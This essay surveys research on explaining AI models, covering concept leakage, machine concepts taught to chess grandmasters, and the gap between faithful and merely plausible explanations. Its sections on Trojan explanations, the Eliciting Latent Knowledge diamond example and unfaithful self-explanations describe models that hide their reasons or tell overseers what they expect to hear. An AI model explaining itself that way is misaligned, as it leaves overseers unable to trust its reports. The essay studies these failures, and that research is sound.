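A concept bottleneck model is a network designed so that nobody has to name its concepts after training. It first predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as "black wings", and then uses them to predict the answer, such as the species of bird. A user can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

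Counting how often such a model's concepts agree with the labels may be a poor way to check it. For example, an imaginary model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concept "tail". The photographs are divided equally among the four kinds in the table, so knowing whether a tail is visible doesn't help identify the species.

| Photograph | Model's score for "tail" | Rounded | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
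| cat, no tail visible | 0.1 | no | no |
| dog, no tail visible | 0.2 | no | no |
| cat, tail visible | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| dog, tail visible | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The rounded score predicts the concept with 100 per cent accuracy. But the exact score also encodes the species, so the second half of the model can use it to tell cats from dogs perfectly, which researchers call concept leakage. The variable violates the condition against mixing because replacing a cat with a dog changes the score even if the tail stays the same.

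Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the second half of the model picks the species whose usual tail score is nearest. A user sees that the cat in a photograph has a tail and raises the score from 0.8 to 1. The nearest usual score is now 0.9, the one for dogs, so the model changes its answer to "dog", although the user has only confirmed what the rounded score already showed.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage as

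I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c\*, y)/H(y),

with negative results counted as 0. The first term is the share of uncertainty about the answer y that the model's score c removes, and the second is the share that the true concept c\* removes. In the example the result is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler sign of leakage, which is that a model is more accurate than the best possible predictor with the true concepts. That predictor would get half of the cats and dogs right, and the leaky model gets all of them right.

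Marconato and colleagues test whether a machine's concepts leak other information. They compare the best predictor that can use the concepts with the best one that can't, on a task that should not depend on them. In their example, a model learns to represent the shape and size of small figures in an image. If another predictor can use these two variables to tell which corner a figure is nearer to, information about position has leaked into them. The researchers prove that aligned concepts can't leak in this way.

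They also say that zero leakage shows the concepts contain no information about the other factors, but a test on a single task can't show that. For example, if the variables contain a figure's height in the image and the task is to tell left from right, the test will find no leakage.

### How much do bottleneck models leak?

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before using it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. Rounding would solve the problem with the tail, but it doesn't always work. If a model sometimes detects a tail that isn't there, but only for dogs, the species can still be inferred from its mistakes after rounding. Other designers instead represent each concept with a list of numbers, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for leakage.

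*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. On a measure of leakage, the extra information that concepts carry about the answer, a standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and one that uses lists of numbers scored 0.098. ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which means its concepts don't explain its answers.

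Leakage can be severe when the concept labels come from another AI system. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested models after shuffling the concept information. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing (10 per cent accuracy with ten classes). The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. An earlier design that needs no human labels leaked strongly, because its final step could work out the class from the exact concept values.

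Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage altogether, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" will do badly unless some information about scales gets through in another way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model still responds properly when users correct its concepts, and proposes training models to give the right answer when someone has set every concept to its true value. This training would discourage the mistake with the cat.

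Leakage would not make the missing concept visible, though. A person who reads "four legs, long tail, therefore reptile" would not learn that scales had determined the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either when the list of concepts is incomplete. This seems wrong about the step from concepts to answer, because a reader can retrace that step exactly if the model uses only the listed concepts, even if the answer is often wrong. Leakage makes the model more accurate but leaves part of that step unexplained.

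With scales, the obvious solution is to add the missing word to the list. That is harder if the network has learned something nobody has a word for.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect this to be common. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover. The new name might also make researchers less inclined to see what they hoped to see.

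One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe an unfamiliar concept in a sentence or a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but ask what it would be like to talk about houses without the word "house". Each mention would need a long description, and we could not form compounds such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it is weaker than the claim in their paper's title, because it allows that an explanation in old words may exist.

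In their experiments, they added one new word at a time to Gemma, Google's language model. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts containing it. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

| New word for | How they trained it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| keeping to a requested length | preferred responses kept to the length, rejected ones did not | the ordinary model never produced the long responses requested; with the new word, many more met the limits |
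| variety | preferred responses differed from earlier ones | guesses at a number from 1 to 9 became much more varied |
| what Gemma rates as good | preferred responses were those Gemma scored highest | requests for "extremely good" responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own ratings, and "extremely not good" ones 3.2 |

In the guessing game, someone choosing at random would find the right number within 10 guesses 69 per cent of the time. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right one even with 100 guesses.

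People use the words for length and variety to tell the model what they want, so these words are evidence about control. Only the word for "good" helped the researchers learn about the model. They learned from its use that Gemma favours effusive writing and gives refusals low scores. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", Gemma refused, although they had never trained the word in a negative sentence. But they reported these findings in ordinary English, and nobody tested whether other people could learn the word. The experiments show that a new word can pick out something in a model, but not that people come to share the concept.

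Evidence from chess gives the premise some support. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

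### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can acquire a machine's concepts. AlphaZero compares possible sequences of moves in a position. The researchers looked for directions in its activations along which the sequence it preferred scored at least as high as the inferior one at every step. They represented each direction as a vector v with as few nonzero entries as possible, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and inferior sequences.

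This produced a large number of candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

1. **Can it be taught?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
2. **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed a further 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

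Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study with three phases. Each player solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase. They gave the players no names or descriptions of the concepts and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

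| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the king's defences enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. He called the idea in another of these puzzles "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not capture the concept fully.

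The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Also, no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. As the researchers acknowledge, the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although experts at this level already do that routinely.

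It is also unclear how much the players learned about AlphaZero. The filters tested whether a concept was useful and new, not whether overwriting it inside AlphaZero would change the chosen move. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) found that research in this area is often ambiguous about whether the goal is to understand the model or the subject it deals with. A grandmaster who wins more games benefits either way, but explaining AlphaZero's choice still requires the causal test.

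### Building the map from both ends

The chess study makes it plausible that an explanation can use a concept its audience doesn't have yet. Marconato and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it compares the machine's variables with a person's concepts at a given time, and people can learn. After the person has been taught the new concept, one can let them adjust the variables again, including the one for that concept, and test whether they can predict what changing it does. The conditions for a match are the same as for a concept the person already had.

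Holmberg and colleagues describe a middle option between translating into existing concepts and inventing new ones. They borrow it from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with similar ones that are more exact and more useful. In the paper's example, "zebra" becomes "horse-like" and "striped", and one can then ask how much a network's answer depends on the stripes.

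How far an explanation should depart from familiar vocabulary depends on who is asking. A rejected loan applicant who asks whether her postcode counted against her has used familiar terms, and a lender that answered with a concept she had to study first would be avoiding the question. An engineer who works with the same network every day can take the time to learn new terms, but must still be able to understand the concepts behind them. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Schut and colleagues chose chess champions as the people most likely to grasp AlphaZero's ideas, so the result may not carry over to ordinary players.

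A developer could fix the leaky "tail" score by retraining the model until the score depended only on the tail. Alternatively, users could learn that 0.1 and 0.8 mean a cat while 0.2 and 0.9 mean a dog, and read both the tail and the type of animal from one number. This second fix leaves the model unchanged, but it works only if people stop calling the variable "tail".

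## How does explaining a machine differ from telling people what they would expect?

The postcode lender case showed that an explanation can use familiar words and still be false, or sound wrong even though it is true. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is therefore a poor way to test whether it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether it matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with reasons that people wrote for the same case has a similar defect. We also want explanations of a model's mistakes, and a person's reasons for the right answer don't show how the model reached a wrong one. Some systems train a separate component to write explanations by imitating human ones. This training makes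 the explanations sound human but doesn't tie them to what the model did.

The argument is slightly too strong, because people can know one fact about a model without understanding all of it. A clerk who knows that the lender's network receives only postcodes can reject the income explanation. But this requires knowledge of the network, so someone who saw only the application, the decision and the explanation could not do it.

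Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Suppose the model relies on the defendant's neighbourhood. If the explanation includes this, the judge can object to the use of that information. If the explanation is clearly incoherent, the judge will probably distrust the prediction. But if it gives previous convictions as the reason, the judge may accept it and pass a longer sentence because of something that played no part in the prediction.

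A false explanation can still help people make better decisions, so measuring their decisions doesn't show whether an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. When the model is right, the tool highlights random nouns and verbs, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users trust highlighted nouns and verbs more, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though the highlights misrepresent the model's reasoning.

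### Reading intentions into a true explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from an accurate explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses classifiers made of two networks. A selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input.

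Training could produce a selector that determines the answer itself and encodes it in its choice of words. For example, it could select words near the start of a film review if the review is positive and words near the end if it is negative. The predictor would then need only the position of the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. A reader who sees the selected words would assume that the model chose them for their meaning and then weighed them.

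To test whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one design, it guessed right for 69 per cent of film reviews, where chance would give 50 per cent, and for 41 per cent of news articles in four categories, where chance would give 25 per cent. For a more recent design, it guessed right for only 54 per cent of film reviews. These results show that the positions contained information about the decisions, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, they don't prove that any predictor used the code. Reviewers might tend to put praise and criticism in different places.

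A selector can also hide its reasons without using a code. In one imaginary review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector might classify the review as negative because it mentions Iran, then pass on only the word "disappointed", having learned in training that the predictor will classify this as negative. The reader sees a good reason and no sign of the prejudice.

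Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to the way people explain one another's behaviour. We cite causes, but we also attribute beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People do the same with machines. If a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. An explanation should therefore describe the causes correctly, and the model should behave as readers will infer from the explanation.

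They fix this by changing the order of the steps. The predictor first answers from the whole text, the selector then picks words that support this answer, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can then interpret the words only as evidence for the decision, which is the correct interpretation.

### The guarded diamond

The problem is most serious when an AI system has information that the people who judge its explanations lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

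1. The AI considers many sequences of actions that the machinery could carry out, most of them too complicated for people to follow.
2. For each sequence, a prediction model works out what the vault's camera will show.
3. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good.
4. Some sequences let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. Their videos look good too.

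To predict the video after someone tampers with the camera, the model must in some way represent the tampering, which is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say the model "knows" about it. They propose adding a second output, called a reporter, that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

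This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. The *direct translator* converts the model's picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the model records what is at every point in the room, the translator checks whether there is a diamond at any of those points. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

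| Situation | What the video shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody touches the diamond | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| a thief carries it off in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| a thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | obvious tampering | no | no | yes |
| a thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | the diamond | no | yes | no |

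Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which depends only on how its answers compare with the ones people gave. In the first three rows both reporters give the same answers, so the loss can't distinguish them. Adding the fourth row to the training data wouldn't help, because people would label it "yes". If a few such cases get in by accident, they favor the human simulator. Suppose 1 label in 100 is wrong because a theft fooled the person labelling it. The human simulator matches all 100 labels, including the mistake, while the direct translator matches only 99.

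The human simulator's answers are as plausible as possible because they are exactly the answers people would give. Training a system to give explanations that people approve of therefore carries the same risk whenever people can't check them.

One proposed remedy is to have a person operate the machinery, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows about the exploit and labels the case "no". A reporter that simulates the observer now fails on this case, which the direct translator gets right.

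The counterexample is a more thorough simulator. It still uses only human concepts, but it checks all 100 weaknesses, so it finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. It does as well in training as the direct translator. Later, the AI finds a sequence of actions that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect that no human understands. The thorough simulator has no concept of this effect, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

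Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties based on how the reporter works internally. For instance, training could favour simpler reporters, since translating a few concepts may be simpler than simulating a person. But if the prediction model represents the room atom by atom, translating its state into the concept "diamond" may be the more complicated of the two.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a strategy if one can describe any coherent case in which it fails. Its counterexamples therefore don't show that training usually produces human simulators, and the report says it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

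### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They use a causal model with extra variables for an AI's decisions and the score it receives in training. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so the score can't depend on whether the AI is right about that.

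They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour guarantees an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. An AI that predicts what the evaluators will mark as true could earn the same score as an honest one. Like the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps, this shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It also does not rule out strategies that use what happens inside the AI.

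Some researchers hope that training will generalise well in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and then asks it to behave as it would for an ideal one. That may work, but Friedl and colleagues rule out a guarantee for this sort of strategy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) concedes that the problem is not fully solved, but argues that its safety guarantees do not depend on a full solution.

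The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a plan to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that plan is now "mostly on the back burner". ARC is instead trying to use a network's weights to estimate how it will behave, without assuming that it will behave similarly on tested and untested inputs. Paul Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, estimates in *returning to arc* that it has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

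### Models that read other models' activations

Other researchers have built something like a reporter for language models. They copy activations from a target model into a second model, the reader, and ask the reader questions about them in English. The reader's answers should depend on the target, but Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that they often don't.

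They first repeated a common test in which the target is given a phrase, such as the name of a country, and the reader has to give the country's currency. A trained reader was right 64 per cent of the time on average, but so was an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 given the original phrase and no activations. Good results on this test therefore don't show that the reader has learned anything about the target beyond what was in the target's prompt.

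For a harder test, they invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained some models on these people's biographies. They then varied which of the two models had learned the facts.

| Which model learned the invented facts | Score of a perfectly faithful reader | Actual score of the trained reader, across six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| only the target | high | 0% |
| both | high | 15–33% |
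| only the reader | 0% | 12–45% |

The last row shows the most troubling result. The target had no information about these people, but the reader answered from its own stored information as if it were describing the target's activations. The reader is not quite a human simulator, since it isn't predicting what a person would believe. But the danger is similar, because its answers can be right for reasons unrelated to the target. Li and colleagues used two reading methods and fairly small models with 8 billion parameters, so newer readers may do better.

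Further training isn't guaranteed to help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) concerns target models that use a secret word internally but avoid saying it. Readers trained on these models' activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at finding them. A newer design trains the reader together with a third model, which has to rebuild the activations from the reader's description. This rewards descriptions that contain information about the activations, regardless of what people think of the descriptions. The reader may still invent details, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examines whether a richer form of this feedback affects them.

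### Asking a model to explain itself

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask the model. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that these self-explanations tend to be plausible because models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from people's ratings of their responses. They warn that making explanations more appealing may make them less faithful.

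In one of two early tests, Turpin and colleagues (2023) altered a prompt in a way that should not matter and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the change. In one example, a model is asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It picks option B, "plausible", and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swap the two labels, the model still picks B, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders don't usually take throws. Both explanations are about football, but the model seems to have picked B because of its letter.

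Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed the explanation instead. They cut a model's written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the rest of the reasoning to reach its answer.

Tests with misleading cues have become less useful as models have improved. If a model ignores the cue, the cue has no influence for its explanation to mention. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

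Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that does not need the model to make mistakes. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A language model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

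(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right in 70 of 100 cases without the explanation and 79 with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 errors, which gives a score of 0.3. The score uses accuracy without the explanation as a baseline because a predictor can often guess the answer from common sense.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from real data on health, business and income, and from a collection of moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations reduced the predictors' errors, by between 11 and 37 per cent. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78 per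 cent. The actual score was 36 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is respectable and many people hold it, so the explanation is plausible, but it does not describe the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

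Mayne and colleagues think models give misleading explanations mainly because they have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. The results mostly don't support the idea that models give false reasons mainly to hide prejudice. When models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changing their sex, race or age did not. Still, explanations of moral choices were the least informative, with an average score of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes.

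### When the expected explanation is true

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If the replacements help just as much, the first model's own explanations contain no special information about that model.

| Models | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
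| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But the difference is small, since about nine tenths of the benefit came from explanations that another model could write by considering what would make the answer reasonable.

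Those explanations may still have been true. If a model treats a certain kind of chest pain as a sign of heart disease, as a doctor would, an outsider who guesses this is right about the model. When a model behaves as people expect, the plausible explanation is also the faithful one, and a better explanation can be both more plausible and more faithful. But nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether the model behaves as people expect.

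Some evidence also goes against the worry that training models to please people makes their explanations less faithful. Mayne and colleagues examined versions of the Olmo 3 model from different points in its training and found that faithfulness may increase during the later stages, which turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. In early experiments, explanations were also more informative when the model expressed more confidence, so readers who give more weight to confident answers may, on average, be relying on better explanations.

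*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents two methods for writing explanations that are meant to follow the model's actual process while remaining concise and helpful to people. Sun evaluates faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness separately, so that success on one isn't taken as success on another.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures faithfulness separately from agreement with people. The researchers ask models how an input would have to change to change their answer. For example, a model that calls a review negative because the film was "boring" might propose replacing that word with "great". The researchers make the change and check whether the model's answer flips. They also measure how small the change is, since rewriting the whole review as praise would flip the answer without showing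 what mattered. Separately, they compare the changed words with the words people had marked as important. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this comparison should not count towards faithfulness, because it measures agreement with people.

### Why the tests disagree

Studies disagree on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the leading companies' models. They cite a 2025 study in which larger models did better, another from the same year in which larger models did worse, and a 2024 study with mixed results.

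Part of the reason is that Lanham and colleagues test whether the written reasoning produced the answer, while Mayne and colleagues test whether it describes a rule that the answers follow. Suppose a model has to solve 2x + 5 = 15 and writes that it subtracts 5 from both sides and then divides by 2. If a researcher cuts the reasoning off after the first few words, the model still answers 5, because the problem is easy. This counts against the explanation on Lanham and colleagues' test, because the answer did not depend on it. But the explanation lets a reader predict that the model will answer 6 if the equation is 2x + 5 = 17, so it would do well on Mayne and colleagues' test.

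*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses another test. A model rewrites its own explanation to support a different answer, changing as little as possible. It then answers the original question again, this time with the new explanation in its input. If it switches to the new answer, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. A switch shows that the explanation can control the answer, but a model that follows any explanation it is given would also pass, even if the original explanation had no effect on its first answer.

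All of these tests change the input text and observe the output text, so they can't settle claims about the steps in between. Suppose Llama is asked how it adds 27 and 64, and replies that it carries a one. This reply would help people predict its answers to other sums, because carrying gives the right total and Llama is nearly always right, but a description of any other correct method of addition would help too. To check the reply, researchers would have to look for a carry variable inside the network and patch it from one sum into another, with the safeguards against parasite features described earlier.

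An average score is also weak evidence about the rare cases that matter most to Christiano and colleagues, because a human simulator would do well on ordinary questions. Mayne and colleagues note that nobody knows how faithfulness in ordinary settings relates to faithfulness when a model has a reason to hide something.

### Where plausibility is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness are useful for different purposes, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the application. Teaching is the clearest case for plausibility. A student who asks a language model why x is 5 in an equation wants steps she can follow and reuse. The steps must be correct algebra, but it doesn't matter to her whether the network's layers carried them out. Someone who asks why the sky is blue is likewise asking about light and air, not the model.

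Justifying a decision can be another legitimate use. If a fact-checking model rejects a claim and quotes a document that contradicts it, readers can examine the document. If the document is reliable, the verdict is well supported, however the model reached it. Mathematicians likewise publish tidy proofs that may bear little resemblance to how they found their results, and nobody considers this dishonest.

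Offering plausible reasons for a model's output works only if readers can check them and don't mistake them for an account of what the model did. A lender that defends a refusal by citing the applicant's low income may have a sound argument for refusing her, but the argument misleads her if she is asking whether the lender used her postcode. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of doctors who use a model to help with diagnosis and may choose the wrong treatment if they accept an unfaithful explanation without checking it. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis of pneumonia needs to know whether the model relied on the patient's lungs or on a label in the corner of the X-ray, and even an excellent argument for pneumonia would not reveal that.

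## Does a faithful explanation make people understand the model?

If a doctor learns that a model diagnosed pneumonia from a label in the corner of the X-ray, she has a faithful explanation. Whether she understands the model depends on what she can do with that explanation, such as working out which other patients' diagnoses to distrust.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez distinguishes understanding why something happens from knowing why. Someone may know why the planet is warming because they have often heard that greenhouse gases are the cause. But they don't understand why it is warming unless they have some idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883.

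Páez doubts that the standard philosophical accounts of explanation fit neural networks, and proposes judging a simplified model of a network by how well it helps particular people understand the network. The simplified model must match the network closely enough, come with enough information about where it fails, and be comprehensible to its intended users. A parole officer, for example, can't be expected to become a computer scientist and may have little time. According to Páez, none of the methods in a 2018 survey included experiments on how long people take to understand them.

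An explanation can help people understand something even if parts of it are false. An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations but is useful as long as the lines, stations and connections are right. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although it is strictly false. Páez relaxes the demand for truth mainly because true causal explanations of opaque networks seem impossible. Anyone with the network's file can in fact trace the whole computation, but an explanation that people can use still has to simplify it.

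### Gas laws, bats and LIME

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses this point to defend tools like LIME. Critics had argued that such tools produce rationalisations and leave users with only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that LIME's weighted sum is a different calculation from the network's and sometimes gives a different answer, but denies that this rules out understanding. On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information.

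Scientists often get such information from idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods in a model. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this barely affects the gas, so the law is nearly right. A physicist also learns from the false assumption what to ignore. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are clearly false, but they make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats over many nights.

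Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough for people to follow. LIME gives unimportant features a weight of zero to show that they can be ignored. It also concentrates on small changes to one input. In a well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer who knows this can predict that the classifier will probably mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf, even though the network doesn't compute a weighted sum.

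### Which falsehoods are harmless?

Some simplifications mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms spread much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

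Sullivan turns this into tests for explanations. One, called *map*, requires the simplified model to give the same output as the network for every input. Another, called *elimination*, requires

b(X − Y) = b(X),

where b is the network, X is the full set of input features and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing those features must leave the decision unchanged.

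Suppose an analyst summarises the postcode lender's network with the rule "approve people with higher incomes". The rule matches 800 of the 1,000 decisions, not far below the best method in a comparison Sullivan cites, which approached 85 per cent agreement with the network it explained. But the rule omits the postcode, which the network needs to reach its decision, so it fails elimination. If everyone in North had a higher income and everyone in South a lower one, the rule would match every decision in the records and still fail elimination.

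LIME's falsehoods are harder to judge. Fleisher concedes that LIME may show a feature as unimportant even when a large change to it would matter. Imagine a network that approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 and owes no more than 20,000. It refuses a woman who earns 28,000 and owes 5,000. For small changes to her file, only income matters, so LIME would give debt a weight of about zero. This is harmless if she only wants to know why the network refused her. But if she gets a pay rise and also borrows 20,000 for a car, the network will refuse her again.

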